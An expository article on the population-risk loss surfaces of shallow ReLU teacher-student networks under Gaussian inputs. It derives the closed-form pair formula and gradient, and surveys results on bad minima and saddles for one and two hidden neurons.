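# Loss surfaces of shallow ReLU networks under Gaussian inputs and teacher-generated labels, and why the results do not carry over to empirical risk

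## Population risk, empirical risk and the two assumptions

The loss surface of a neural network is the graph of its error as a function of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Gradient descent, the usual training method, repeatedly changes the weights by a small step in the direction that reduces the error fastest. Whether it reaches the best possible weights depends on the shape of the surface. Mathematicians can prove little about that shape for a large network on real data, but much more for small networks with one hidden layer when the inputs come from a normal distribution and a second network of the same kind produces the labels. Physicists studied such pairs of networks with smoother neurons in the 1990s, and since about 2017 machine learning theorists have studied them with the ReLU neurons that are common in practice.

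### The network and its two risks

An input x is a list of d numbers. A hidden neuron with weight vector w computes the weighted sum w·x and passes it through an activation function. The ReLU, or rectified linear unit, returns its argument if positive and zero otherwise, [z]₊ = max(0, z). A one-hidden-layer ReLU network with n neurons adds up their outputs:

f(x) = o₁[w₁·x + b₁]₊ + … + oₙ[wₙ·x + bₙ]₊

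The oᵢ are the output weights and the bᵢ are the biases. Some authors count the output as a layer and call this a two-layer or depth-2 network.

The squared loss on an input x with label y is ½(f(x) − y)². The empirical risk is the average of this loss over a finite dataset of m examples, and the population risk is its expected value over the distribution the examples come from. For any fixed weights, the population risk is the expected value of the empirical risk (Mei, Bai and Montanari, 2016, *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*), and the empirical risk approaches it as m grows.

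Anyone who trains a network on a stored dataset minimizes the empirical risk. They would rather minimize the population risk, which measures error on new data, but they cannot compute it without knowing the data distribution. In one-pass stochastic gradient descent, each step uses a fresh example that is never reused, so the step points, on average, down the slope of the population risk. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, use this link to interpret the minima of the population risk as resting points of one-pass training.

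### Minima, bad minima and saddles

A critical point is a point where the gradient, the vector of first derivatives, is zero. A local minimum is a point whose loss is no higher than that of any point in some small neighbourhood. It is spurious, or bad, if its loss is above the global minimum, the lowest value anywhere on the surface. A saddle is a critical point from which the loss falls in some direction; the function u² − v² has one at the origin. A saddle is strict if the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, has a negative eigenvalue there, which means that the loss curves downward in some direction.

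*Removing Spurious Minima for Planar Features by Skip Connections* (Zimmermann, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes strict local minima, where every other nearby point has a higher loss, from flat ones. Flat minima are common in ReLU networks. Doubling a neuron's input weights and bias and halving its output weight leaves the network's function unchanged, so when the output weights are also trained, a minimum with an active neuron lies on a curve of equally good points. Small changes to a neuron that outputs zero on every input also leave the loss unchanged. Weights on such a plateau can meet the definition of a local minimum even though the loss does not rise in every direction around them.

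### Why researchers wanted surfaces without bad minima

The loss is not convex (shaped like a single bowl), so the success of gradient descent needs explaining. Brutzkus and Globerson (2017), in *Globally Optimal Gradient Descent for a ConvNet with Gaussian Inputs*, recall the worst-case results that training even a three-neuron network is NP-hard and that a single neuron's objective can have exponentially many local minima. Yet gradient descent routinely trains far larger networks.

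One simple explanation would be that the surfaces people meet in practice have no bad minima. Du, Lee and colleagues (2017), in *Gradient Descent Learns One-hidden-layer CNN*, argue that if every saddle is strict and every local minimum is global, then gradient descent with small random perturbations finds a global minimum in polynomial time. Wu, Luo and Lee give much the same motivation in *No Spurious Local Minima in a Two Hidden Unit ReLU Network*. As precedents, Safran and Shamir (2017), in *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, list phase retrieval, matrix completion, dictionary learning and tensor decomposition, all non-convex problems that turned out to have no bad minima under suitable assumptions.

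Having no bad minima is neither necessary nor sufficient for training to succeed. Du and colleagues prove that gradient descent from a random start can reach the global minimum with constant probability on a surface that does have a bad minimum. *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks* (Shamir, 2016) describes objectives that may have no bad minima but are so flat nearly everywhere that gradient methods get no useful signal.

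Some assumption about the data is unavoidable. Brutzkus and Globerson consider a network that applies one weight vector to separate patches of the input and averages the results. They show that finding low-risk weights is NP-complete when the inputs are unrestricted, even if some weights are guaranteed to fit every label. Their proof starts from the problem of dividing a set into k parts so that no listed subset falls inside a single part. It encodes this problem as a small training set, built so that any low-risk weights reveal a valid division.

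Restricting only one side of the data does not help enough either. Shamir gives evidence for this in both directions:

- Take almost any small ReLU network with its output clipped to between 0 and 1 as the target. Given a standard hardness assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm that is indifferent to linear changes of the input coordinates can learn it under every input distribution.
- Take Gaussian inputs and a target that is a periodic function of w·x. The gradient then carries almost no information about w.

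The survey of earlier work in *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (2023) likewise reports that efficient algorithms for ReLU networks existed only for one hidden layer, and only with assumptions on both the weights and the inputs.

### The standard problem

The setting that most of this literature adopted makes strong assumptions on both sides. A teacher, a network with fixed weight vectors v₁, …, vₖ, generates the labels. A student, a network of the same form with trainable vectors w₁, …, wₖ, tries to match it. Inputs follow the standard normal distribution in d dimensions, all output weights equal 1, and there are no biases. The task is to minimize the population risk

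L(w₁, …, wₖ) = E [ ½ ( Σᵢ [wᵢ·x]₊ − Σᵢ [vᵢ·x]₊ )² ],  with x ∼ N(0, I)

Tian (2017) derived an explicit gradient for this risk in *An Analytical Formula of Population Gradient for two-layered ReLU network*, and Safran and Shamir studied its minima. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) still use this risk in *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons*, for the case k = 2.

The problem is realizable, meaning that some setting of the student's weights fits every label exactly. Setting each wᵢ equal to vᵢ works, and so does any reordering, because the order of the neurons does not change their sum. These reorderings make the loss surface non-convex. For example, if the teacher has two perpendicular vectors of length 1, the settings (v₁, v₂) and (v₂, v₁) both have zero loss, and convexity would require zero loss at the point halfway between them. At that point both student neurons equal (v₁ + v₂)/2, and the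 student computes [v₁·x + v₂·x]₊. This agrees with the teacher when v₁·x and v₂·x have the same sign. When the signs differ, the student's output is too low by the smaller of the two absolute values. Averaging half the squared error over the normal distribution gives a loss of 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.09.

Both assumptions simplify the proofs. Expanding the square in L leaves only averages of products such as [u·x]₊[v·x]₊. Because the standard normal distribution is rotationally symmetric, each average depends only on the lengths of u and v and the angle between them, and the risk becomes an explicit formula. Realizability makes the lowest possible loss zero, so to show that a local minimum is bad, one only has to check that its loss is positive.

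Tian's assumption of Gaussian inputs was also more realistic than the assumption in several earlier analyses that neurons switch on and off independently of one another or of the input. That independence does not hold for neurons that share an input.

The case for studying the population risk is less settled. Zimmermann and colleagues value it because it separates the geometry of learning features from the random variation in a finite sample. Brutzkus and Globerson went further, saying they believed it captures the key characteristics of the problem because large datasets are the interesting case. They left finite samples to future work.

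### Variants

Papers in this area change the standard problem in small ways. Some changes, such as omitting a factor of ½ or dividing every weighted sum by √d, are harmless because they rescale the surface or its coordinates without turning a bad minimum into a good one. Changes to the output weights, the biases or the width matter a great deal, and a theorem for one variant need not hold for another.

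Papers differ in whether they train the output weights. Brutzkus and Globerson fix them in their patch network and prove that, under Gaussian inputs, gradient descent reaches the global optimum with high probability in polynomial time. Du and colleagues train the output weights of the same architecture and prove that the population risk then has a spurious local minimum. Zimmermann and colleagues also train the output weights, but their guarantees cover only minima at which none of the student's output weights is negative.

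Adding a bias amounts to giving every input an extra coordinate that always equals 1. Inputs with a constant coordinate don't spread out in every direction, as many proofs require. *Learning a Single Neuron with Bias Using Gradient Descent* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2021) examines how this affects a single neuron. Without a bias, and under mild conditions on the inputs, the only critical points are the teacher's weights and the origin. With a bias, and inputs confined to a ball, there is a region of flat local minima where the bias is so negative that the neuron outputs zero on every input and its gradient vanishes. If the ball is small enough and the bias starts out random like the other weights, gradient descent begins in that region and stays there with probability close to one half. Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so some of these points keep a nonzero gradient, but it is exponentially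 small and makes little difference on a real computer.

The student may also have more neurons than the teacher. Theorists call such a student over-parameterized, whatever the size of the dataset, but Huang and colleagues warn that practitioners usually use the word to mean more parameters than data. Extra width changes the loss surface even near the global minima. For perpendicular teacher vectors of length 1, Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, prove that when the student has as many neurons as the teacher, the surface curves upward in every direction around each global minimum. With one extra student neuron, it is not even convex there. Two student neurons can then combine in any proportion to reproduce one teacher neuron, so the global minima form continuous families instead of isolated points.

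### The objection

Yun, Sra and Jadbabaie (2018), in *Small Nonlinearities in Activation Functions Create Bad Local Minima in Neural Networks*, grant that the two assumptions make the risk computable and its minimum zero, but call the assumptions "somewhat unrealistic". Real inputs are not Gaussian, no neural network generated the labels of a real dataset, and training minimizes an empirical risk rather than the population risk. Each of these differences undermines a different part of the reasoning above.

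The empirical risk averages the loss over m Gaussian inputs labelled by the teacher, rather than over the whole Gaussian distribution. The student can still reach zero loss by copying the teacher. But a finite set of points is not rotationally symmetric, so the formula in terms of the weight vectors' lengths and angles no longer holds. The loss surface also has a crease at the weights where a neuron switches on or off for a data point, which averaging over the whole distribution would smooth out. Mei and colleagues point out that the empirical risk can have several local minima even when it is close to the population risk everywhere.

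If we instead remove the teacher but keep the Gaussian average, the formula for the part of the risk that involves only the student's neurons still holds. But the lowest achievable loss is now unknown and probably positive, so a local minimum with positive loss may be global. The same problem can arise with a teacher that has more neurons than the student, because the global minimum may then have positive loss, as Zimmermann and colleagues note.

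When a teacher generates the labels and the inputs are not Gaussian, the minimum population risk is still zero, but the formula for Gaussian inputs no longer holds in general. Tian observes that any distribution with the Gaussian's rotational symmetry gives a gradient of similar form, so part of the Gaussian result depends only on that symmetry.

Finite samples and non-Gaussian inputs can be hard to distinguish, because a finite dataset is itself a distribution that puts equal weight on m points. Brutzkus and Globerson use this fact in their hardness proof. The two differ in how more data affects them. Drawing more Gaussian examples brings the empirical risk closer to the population risk of the standard problem, but if the inputs aren't Gaussian or no teacher generated the labels, more data doesn't change that.

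Yun and colleagues drop all three idealizations. Their network, unlike Safran and Shamir's, also has trained output weights and biases, so a difference between the two papers' results could come from the architecture or the data.

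## How Gaussian inputs give the population risk a closed form

Expanding the square in the standard risk L produces one average, E([w·x]₊[v·x]₊), for every pair of neurons, where w and v may each belong to the student or the teacher. When the inputs are standard normal, this average has a short formula:

P(w, v) = E([w·x]₊[v·x]₊) = (|w||v|/2π) (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)

Here |w| is the length of w, and θ is the angle between w and v, from 0 to π. Summing this formula over all pairs gives the risk, and differentiating the risk gives the gradient.

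### Deriving the pair formula

In their proof, Zimmermann and colleagues use four steps to reduce the average from an integral over d dimensions to an integral over part of a circle.

1. Take out the lengths. Multiplying a ReLU's argument by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number, so P(w, v) is |w||v| times its value for unit vectors.
2. Project onto a plane. Only w·x and v·x matter, and both depend only on the projection of x onto the plane that contains w and v. That projection is itself a standard normal vector, in two dimensions, so d drops out.
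3. Rotate. The two-dimensional normal distribution looks the same after any rotation, so we may place w at (1, 0) and v at (cos θ, sin θ).
4. Switch to polar coordinates. Write the projected input as (R cos a, R sin a). The angle a is uniform on the circle and independent of R, and R² has mean 2, because it is the sum of two squares with mean 1 each.

The two neurons now output R[cos a]₊ and R[cos(a − θ)]₊. The first is active when a is within 90 degrees of 0, and the second when a is within 90 degrees of θ. Both are active on the arc from θ − π/2 to π/2, which has length π − θ. Integrating over that arc gives, for unit vectors,

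P = (2/2π) ∫ cos a cos(a − θ) da = (1/2π) ∫ [cos θ + cos(2a − θ)] da = (1/2π) [(π − θ) cos θ + sin θ]

The formula is easy to check at three angles. At θ = 0° the neurons coincide and the formula gives 1/2, which is right because a neuron with a unit weight vector is active on half the inputs, and (w·x)² has mean 1 on that half. At θ = 180° the neurons are never active together, and the formula gives 0. At θ = 90° w·x and v·x are independent, and the formula gives 1/(2π), the square of each neuron's mean output 1/√(2π).

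*Kernel Methods for Deep Learning* (Cho and Saul, 2009) evaluates this integral with inputs and weights exchanged, holding two inputs fixed and averaging over random Gaussian weights. The result, the arc-cosine kernel of order one, is twice the pair formula. It measures how similar two inputs are after passing through an infinitely wide layer of random ReLU neurons. Later papers by Tian and by Safran and Shamir applied the integral to the loss surface.

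### The risk in terms of lengths and angles

With the pair formula, the risk of the standard problem becomes

L = ½ Σᵢⱼ P(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σᵢⱼ P(wᵢ, vⱼ) + ½ Σᵢⱼ P(vᵢ, vⱼ)

The last sum depends only on the teacher, so it is constant. P shrinks as the angle between its two vectors grows. For fixed lengths, the first sum therefore falls when the student's neurons spread apart, and the second term lowers the risk when they turn towards the teacher's neurons. These effects compete, because turning several student neurons towards the same teacher neuron also brings them closer together.

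For a single student neuron w and a single teacher neuron v, the risk is

L(w) = |w|²/4 + |v|²/4 − P(w, v)

If both are unit vectors at 90 degrees, this is 1/4 + 1/4 − 1/(2π) = 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. The risk of a unit student increases with the angle, from 0 at 0 degrees to 0.196 at 60, 0.341 at 90, 0.446 at 120 and 0.5 at 180. A student with w = 0 always outputs zero and has risk 1/4, which is lower than the risk of a perpendicular unit student. The best length for a perpendicular student is 1/π, which gives a risk of about 0.225.

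The formula also reproduces the risk from the previous section's two-neuron example, in which both student neurons sit at the midpoint of two perpendicular unit teacher vectors. The student sum contributes 1/2, the cross terms −(3/4 + 1/π), and the teacher sum 1/2 + 1/(2π), for a total of 1/4 − 1/(2π).

### The gradient

To differentiate P(w, v) with respect to w, consider lengthening w and turning it separately. Lengthening w changes P in proportion. Turning w towards v reduces θ, and the derivative of sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ with respect to θ is −(π − θ) sin θ. Let n be the unit vector perpendicular to w, in the plane of w and v and on v's side. Adding the two contributions gives

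∇P = (|v|/2π) [ (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ) w/|w| + (π − θ) sin θ n ]

Since v = |v|(cos θ w/|w| + sin θ n), the terms with π − θ combine into a multiple of v. The gradient of the one-neuron risk is therefore

∇L(w) = w/2 − (1/2π) ( |v| sin θ w/|w| + (π − θ) v )

Tian obtained this formula directly, without first computing the risk. His version carries an extra factor N, the number of samples, because his loss is a sum over samples instead of an average. He interpreted the two terms in the bracket by looking at the inputs on which both neurons are active. The term in v is proportional to the share of such inputs, which is (π − θ)/2π. The term in w/|w| appears because those inputs lie unevenly around w. He also rearranged the gradient as

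∇L(w) = ½(w − v) + (1/2π) ( θv − |v| sin θ w/|w| )

The first part is the gradient a linear neuron would get from half the data, and the second corrects for the nonlinearity. When w and v are perpendicular unit vectors, the gradient is about 0.341w − 0.25v, so a small step of gradient descent shortens w and tilts it towards v.

Averaging over the inputs smooths out the ReLU's corner everywhere except at w = 0, where the gradient has no single limit. The gradient tends to −v/2 if w shrinks to zero while pointing in the direction of v, and to zero if w points in the opposite direction. Tian's convergence proof for one neuron therefore has to avoid the origin.

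With several neurons, each pair contributes a term of the same kind. Write G(w, v) for the gradient of P(w, v) with respect to w, so that G(w, w) = w/2. Then

∇ᵢL = Σⱼ G(wᵢ, wⱼ) − Σⱼ G(wᵢ, vⱼ)

where ∇ᵢ is the gradient with respect to wᵢ. Every term is a combination of weight vectors, so gradient descent never moves a student neuron out of the subspace that the teacher's vectors and the student's starting vectors span. Differentiating again gives the population Hessian, which matters when comparing the risk with its finite-sample version.

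Zimmermann and colleagues express both the risk and its gradient through a single function. In the notation used here, and up to a constant factor, it is

F(u) = Σᵢ P(wᵢ, u) − Σⱼ P(vⱼ, u)

F(u) is the average product of the student's error, f(x) minus the label, and the output of a test neuron with weight vector u. The risk equals ½(Σᵢ F(wᵢ) − Σⱼ F(vⱼ)), and ∇ᵢL is the gradient of F with respect to u at u = wᵢ, with the student's weights in F held fixed. Adding a neuron with weight vector u to the student changes the risk by F(u) + |u|²/4. Along a fixed direction, F(u) is proportional to |u|, so if F is negative in that direction, a short enough u lowers the risk.

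### Splitting the ReLU into an even and a linear part

The identity [z]₊ = |z|/2 + z/2 splits every bias-free ReLU network into two pieces. The first is a network with activation |z|/2, whose output is the same at x and −x. The second is the linear function ½(Σᵢ wᵢ)·x, whose output changes sign. The product of an even and an odd function is odd, so its average is zero whenever x and −x are equally likely. The squared error therefore has no cross term, and as Zimmermann and colleagues show,

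L = L_even + ⅛ |Σᵢ wᵢ − Σⱼ vⱼ|²

where L_even is the risk of the student and teacher with |z|/2 in place of the ReLU. The second term has this simple form because the average of (u·x)² is |u|² when the inputs have identity covariance, meaning uncorrelated coordinates with variance 1.

When a single student neuron w and a single teacher neuron v are perpendicular and both have length 1, |w − v|² = 2. The linear part of the risk is then 1/4, and the even part is 1/4 − 1/(2π), or about 0.091. In the two-neuron example, the student's vectors have the same sum as the teacher's, so the linear part is zero and the even part is the entire risk.

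L_even does not change when a neuron flips from w to −w, because |w·x| stays the same. Only the linear term is affected by that sign change, and it depends on the weight vectors only through their sum. A network with a trainable linear connection from input to output can cancel the linear term completely, and Zimmermann and colleagues' theorem about such networks starts from this fact.

### The risk as a sum over tensors

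Ge, Lee and Ma (2017), in *Learning One-hidden-layer Neural Networks with Landscape Design*, derived a third form of the same risk. It uses the Hermite polynomials, which begin with h₀ = 1, h₁ = z and h₂ = (z² − 1)/√2. For a standard normal z, the product of two different Hermite polynomials averages to zero and the square of each averages to one. For two correlated normal variables u·x and v·x, where u and v are unit vectors, the average of hₚ(u·x)hₚ(v·x) is (u·v)ᵖ, and the average of hₚ(u·x)h_q(v·x) is zero when p and q differ.

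Writing the ReLU as c₀h₀ + c₁h₁ + c₂h₂ + … turns the pair formula into a power series in the cosine of the angle:

P(u, v) = c₀² + c₁² (u·v) + c₂² (u·v)² + …

Expanding the closed formula in powers of cos θ gives the coefficients c₀² = 1/(2π), c₁² = 1/4, c₂² = 1/(4π) and c₄² = 1/(48π). The odd coefficients from c₃ onward are zero.

The p-th tensor power of a vector w, written w^⊗p, is the array of all products of p of its coordinates. For p = 1 it is w itself, and for p = 2 it is the matrix with entries wᵢwⱼ. The inner product of u^⊗p and v^⊗p is (u·v)ᵖ, so each power in the series becomes an inner product of tensors. Make all weight vectors unit vectors by moving their lengths into the output weights, aᵢ for the student and aᵢ* for the teacher. Then

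L = ½ Σₚ cₚ² ‖ Σᵢ aᵢ wᵢ^⊗p − Σᵢ aᵢ* vᵢ^⊗p ‖²

where ‖·‖² adds up the squares of all the entries. Ge and colleagues omit the factor ½ and allow noisy labels. Noise that has mean zero and is independent of the input only adds a constant to the population risk.

The term for p = 0 compares the total output weight of the two networks. The term for p = 1 compares the sums of the weight vectors, and its coefficient, ½ · ¼ = ⅛, is the same as in the even-linear split. The other terms all have even p and, together with the p = 0 term, make up L_even. Ge and colleagues interpret the whole sum as many simultaneous tensor decomposition problems, in which the student has to rebuild the teacher's tensors using the same small set of vectors for every p.

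The coefficients fall quickly. Their squares sum to 1/2, and the terms for p = 0, 1 and 2 contribute about 0.489 of that total of 0.5. But low-order tensors often do not determine the teacher's individual vectors. For example, let the teacher have three perpendicular unit vectors, and let the student's vectors be those three rotated by 60 degrees around their sum. The two networks have the same number of neurons, the same vector sum and the same matrix Σ wᵢwᵢᵀ, which is the identity, so the entire risk comes from p = 4 and above. By the pair formula, this risk is about 0.024, only 2% of the risk of a student that outputs zero, although every student vector is at least 48 degrees away from every teacher vector.

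### Overlaps

Physicists use a description that dates from before the ReLU became common. In 1995 Saad and Solla, in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks*, collected the inner products of the weight vectors into three matrices:

- Q, with entries wᵢ·wⱼ, for pairs of student neurons
- R, with entries wᵢ·vⱼ, for a student neuron and a teacher neuron
- T, with entries vᵢ·vⱼ, for pairs of teacher neurons

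With Gaussian inputs, the weighted sums that enter the neurons are jointly normal with mean zero, and their covariances are the overlaps Q, R and T. These covariances fully determine the distribution, so any average over the neurons' outputs is a function of Q, R and T. Saad and Solla applied this to neurons with the smooth activation erf(z/√2), where erf is the error function. The average product of the outputs of student neurons i and j is then (2/π) arcsin( Qᵢⱼ / √((1 + Qᵢᵢ)(1 + Qⱼⱼ)) ).

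For ReLU neurons, Huang and colleagues write the pair formula as

P(wᵢ, wⱼ) = (1/2π) [ √(QᵢᵢQⱼⱼ − Qᵢⱼ²) + Qᵢⱼ arccos(−Qᵢⱼ/√(QᵢᵢQⱼⱼ)) ]

This is the formula above in different notation, with the square root equal to |wᵢ||wⱼ| sin θ and the arccosine equal to π − θ. The overlaps here also carry a factor of 1/d, because every weighted sum is divided by √d.

The overlaps are enough to describe training as well as the risk. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the step size goes to zero, the overlap wᵢ·vₙ changes at the rate −∇ᵢL·vₙ. Since ∇ᵢL is a combination of weight vectors with coefficients that depend on their lengths and angles, this rate depends only on the overlaps. The rate of change of Q also depends only on the overlaps, and T is constant. Q and R therefore follow a closed system of differential equations, and neither changes at a critical point of the risk.

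These equations are exact for Gaussian inputs and do not contain d. A student and a teacher with 17 neurons each, the size Huang and colleagues simulate most, have 153 distinct entries in Q and 289 in R. That makes 442 numbers, whether the student has 17,000 weights (d = 1,000) or 17 million. Huang and colleagues reduce the system to 11 equations by assuming that the neurons fall into two groups with identical overlaps inside each group. The overlaps must be inner products of real vectors, so they cannot take arbitrary values. For this reason, Huang and colleagues perturb the weights rather than the overlaps when they test whether a point is stable.

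Saad and Solla studied one-pass training, so the randomness of individual examples adds a term to their equation for Q. This term is proportional to the square of the learning rate and becomes negligible when the learning rate is small. They also assumed only that the input coordinates were uncorrelated with mean zero and variance one, but treated the weighted sums as normal. This is exact for Gaussian inputs and an approximation for others, usually a good one when each sum has many independent terms and none of them dominates.

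### Which step needs which assumption

The derivations above need different properties of the inputs, and few of them need the full normal distribution.

| Result | Inputs | Neurons |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The risk is a sum over pairs of neurons | Any with finite variance | Any, if a teacher generates the labels |
| Lengths factor out of each pair | Any with finite variance | ReLU without bias |
| Each pair depends only on lengths and angle | Rotationally symmetric | Any |
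| The even and linear parts separate | x and −x equally likely, identity covariance | ReLU without bias |
| The tensor form | Gaussian | Any activation whose square has a finite average |

For bias-free ReLU neurons, the whole pair formula needs only rotational symmetry. A rotationally symmetric input is a random direction multiplied by an independent random length. The product [w·x]₊[v·x]₊ scales with the square of that length, so its average depends on the length only through the mean square. Standard normal inputs have mean squared length d, so inputs uniform on a sphere of radius √d give exactly the same population risk. Tian wrote the gradient for rotationally symmetric inputs with two unspecified functions of the angle, and this argument shows that those functions match the Gaussian ones up to a constant factor.

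The formulas also extend to Gaussian inputs with correlated coordinates. Ge and colleagues point out that a linear change of coordinates turns these into standard normal inputs, provided the weight vectors change to match. Lengths and angles in the formulas are then measured in the new coordinates. But teacher vectors that were perpendicular in the old coordinates may not be perpendicular in the new ones, so a theorem that assumes perpendicular teacher vectors does not automatically apply.

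Without rotational symmetry, the angle no longer determines the average. Suppose d = 2 and x is equally likely to be any of the four points (±1, ±1). These inputs have mean zero and identity covariance, and x and −x are equally likely. For w = (1, 0) and v = (0, 1), both neurons are active at one of the four points, and P(w, v) = 1/4. If we rotate both vectors by 45 degrees, they are still perpendicular, but no data point activates both neurons, so P(w, v) = 0. The one-neuron risk is 1/4 in the first case and 1/2 in the second, while Gaussian inputs give 0.341 in both. The even-linear split still holds, with the linear part equal to 1/4 in both cases and the even part rising from 0 to 1/4.

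The formula can fail less badly in high dimensions. Tian simulated inputs drawn uniformly from a cube centred on the origin and found that his formula fitted well for large d, up to an overall scale factor, but he did not prove this.

In a finite sample of Gaussian inputs, the pair formula holds only approximately, and the cross term between the even and linear parts does not vanish except in special cases, such as when the dataset contains −x for every x.

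Biases also make a closed form harder to get, even with Gaussian inputs. The output of a neuron [w·x + b]₊ no longer scales with the length of the input, and the boundary of its active region no longer passes through the origin. The average for a pair of neurons then involves the probability that two correlated normal variables both exceed given thresholds, which has no elementary formula in general.

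The pair formula does not extend to deeper networks. A second hidden layer receives ReLU outputs, which are never negative and are each zero half the time, so its inputs are neither Gaussian nor rotationally symmetric. Tian found that the gradient of a deeper network is still a student term minus a teacher term, but each term depends on the weights of the layers above. Zimmermann and colleagues restrict their analysis to one hidden layer because the pair formula has "no counterpart for deeper networks".

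Cho and Saul give a formula for many layers, which applies the arc-cosine kernel to its own output once per layer. The formula models very wide networks with random weights, and its value depends only on the two inputs and the number of layers. Computing a loss surface instead requires averaging over inputs for each particular setting of finitely many weights.

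## One and two hidden neurons: when the population risk has no bad minima

For a single neuron, the gradient formula of the previous section gives every critical point in a few lines. The two-neuron case stayed open from 2017 to 2026. In both cases the population risk has no bad minima if the output weights are fixed at 1 and, for two neurons, the teacher's vectors have equal length and are at most 90 degrees apart. Training the output weights can create a bad minimum even when the hidden layer has only one weight vector.

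### One neuron

Away from the origin, the gradient for a student w and a teacher v at an angle θ is a linear combination of the two vectors in which v has the coefficient −(π − θ)/2π. If θ is strictly between 0 and π, this coefficient is nonzero and w and v point along different lines, so the gradient cannot be zero. At θ = π the gradient is w/2, which is also nonzero. At θ = 0 it is (w − v)/2, which is zero only at w = v.

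The origin needs separate treatment because the risk has no gradient there. It still has a slope in each direction. Moving a distance t from the origin along a unit vector u changes the risk by

t²/4 − t |v| (sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2π

where θ is now the angle between u and v. The bracket is positive at every angle below 180 degrees, so the risk starts to fall in every direction except the one directly away from v, where it rises as t²/4. The origin is therefore not a local minimum, and the teacher's vector is the only one.

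Under gradient flow, the part of −∇L perpendicular to w turns w towards v, so θ can only shrink. The length of w changes at the rate −|w|/2 + |v|(sin θ + (π − θ) cos θ)/2π. If θ < π, this rate is positive when w is short, so w cannot shrink to zero. The flow therefore converges to v from every starting point except the origin and the ray directly opposite v, on which w shrinks towards zero without turning. A random starting point lies on that ray with probability zero.

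Tian proved a weaker guarantee by following the distance between w and v. He showed that this distance shrinks whenever it is less than |v|, that is, whenever w is inside the ball centred on v whose surface passes through the origin. Very close to the origin, this ball is nearly a half-space, so a small random start falls inside it almost half the time. If the start is uniform in a ball around the origin of radius at most ε√(2π/(d + 1))|v|, the probability of reaching v is at least (1 − ε)/2. If the radius is instead γ|v| for some γ > 1, the chance of starting inside Tian's ball is at most γ⁻ᵈ. The factor of one half comes from the method of proof, since starts outside Tian's ball also succeed by the turning argument above.

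### Tian's two-neuron problem

Now let the teacher have two unit vectors v₁ and v₂ at an angle α, and the student two vectors w₁ and w₂. Li and colleagues credit Tian with the conjecture that this risk has no bad minima, but the conjecture in his 2017 paper is narrower and more technical.

When both student vectors lie in the plane spanned by the teacher vectors v₁ and v₂, part of the gradient equations fixes the students' lengths at a critical point once their directions are known. Substituting these lengths into a remaining equation gives a sum with one term per teacher neuron, and the sum must be zero. Tian conjectured that a term is positive if its teacher vector lies between the two student vectors and negative if it lies outside them. Two terms of the same sign cannot add up to zero, so if the conjecture holds, two students that point in different directions cannot form a critical point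 when both lie between the teacher vectors or both lie outside them.

Tian evaluated the sign on a grid of 10,000 by 10,000 points and found no counterexample, but he had no proof. Even if the conjecture is true, his argument does not cover the case where one student vector lies between the teacher vectors and the other lies outside. For students with a vector outside the teacher plane, he showed only that critical points are never isolated when d is at least 4, because rotating the space while keeping the teacher plane fixed turns one such point into another.

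In 2018, Wu and colleagues removed the unproved assumption in a narrower setting, where the teacher vectors are perpendicular and the student vectors are fixed at length 1. They proved that every local minimum is global in this setting. Their theorem does not cover student vectors of other lengths, and ordinary gradient descent changes both length and direction.

### The two-neuron theorem

In October 2026 Li and colleagues proved the result without restricting the lengths of the student vectors. Their theorem covers unit teacher vectors at any angle α up to 90 degrees. It shows that every critical point where both student vectors are nonzero is either a global minimum, with the student vectors equal to v₁ and v₂ in some order, or a saddle with a direction of negative curvature. They describe it as the first complete classification of this kind for a ReLU teacher with more than one neuron.

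The saddles are built around the bisector, the direction halfway between v₁ and v₂. Two lengths appear in their description:

r₊ = (2/π) ( sin(α/2) + (π − α/2) cos(α/2) )

r₋ = (2/π) ( sin(α/2) − (α/2) cos(α/2) )

These are the best lengths for a single neuron that points along the bisector or directly against it. For perpendicular teacher vectors, the formulas give the following saddles:

| Position of the two student vectors | Lengths | Risk |
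| --- | --- | --- |
| Both along the bisector | Any two that add up to r₊ = 1.511 | 0.089 |
| Both against the bisector | Any two that add up to r₋ = 0.097 | 0.657 |
| One along it, one against it | 1.511 and 0.097 | 0.086 |
| Mirror images on either side of the teacher plane, each 28.9 degrees from the bisector | 0.847 each | 0.074 |

For comparison, a student that outputs zero has risk 0.659. When both vectors point the same way along the bisector line, the student computes the same function as a single neuron, however the total length is divided between them. Tian had already found the saddles with both vectors along the bisector, but his argument did not cover those with one vector along it and one against it. The mirror-image saddles need at least three input dimensions. From four dimensions on they form a continuous family, as his rotation argument implies, because the two student vectors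 can leave the teacher plane in any perpendicular direction.

The theorem does not cover points where a student vector is zero, since the risk is not differentiable there, but the pair formula shows that none of these points is a local minimum. Suppose w₂ = 0 and w₁ is not zero, and let w₂ grow slightly in the direction opposite to w₁. The two students are then never active on the same input, so their interaction is zero. At least one teacher neuron is active together with the new w₂, because v₁ and v₂ cannot both point along w₁. The risk therefore falls in proportion to the length of w₂. If both students are zero, growing one of them along v₁ lowers the risk. Together with the theorem, this means that the whole surface has no bad minima for α up to 90 degrees.

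The theorem does not cover obtuse teacher angles, teacher vectors of unequal length, or the empirical risk. For almost every finite dataset, Yun and colleagues construct bad minima of the empirical risk in networks with as few as two hidden neurons, although these networks also have trainable biases and output weights.

### Why there are no other critical points

Setting the gradient with respect to w₁ to zero and multiplying by −2π gives

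(π − θ₁₁) v₁ + (π − θ₁₂) v₂ + c₁w₁ − (π − γ) w₂ = 0

Here θ₁₁ and θ₁₂ are the angles from w₁ to the two teacher vectors, γ is the angle between the student vectors, and c₁ is a number that depends on the lengths and angles. The equation for w₂ has the same form. The sum of the first two terms, which we call the teacher's pull on w₁, always lies in the teacher plane. Li and colleagues solve the two equations in three steps.

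**Reduction to three dimensions.** The pull drops out of the part of the equation perpendicular to the teacher plane, and the remaining terms make the perpendicular parts of w₁ and w₂ multiples of each other. (If γ is 180 degrees, this holds anyway because the students point in opposite directions.) All four vectors therefore lie in the space spanned by the teacher plane and one extra direction, however large d is.

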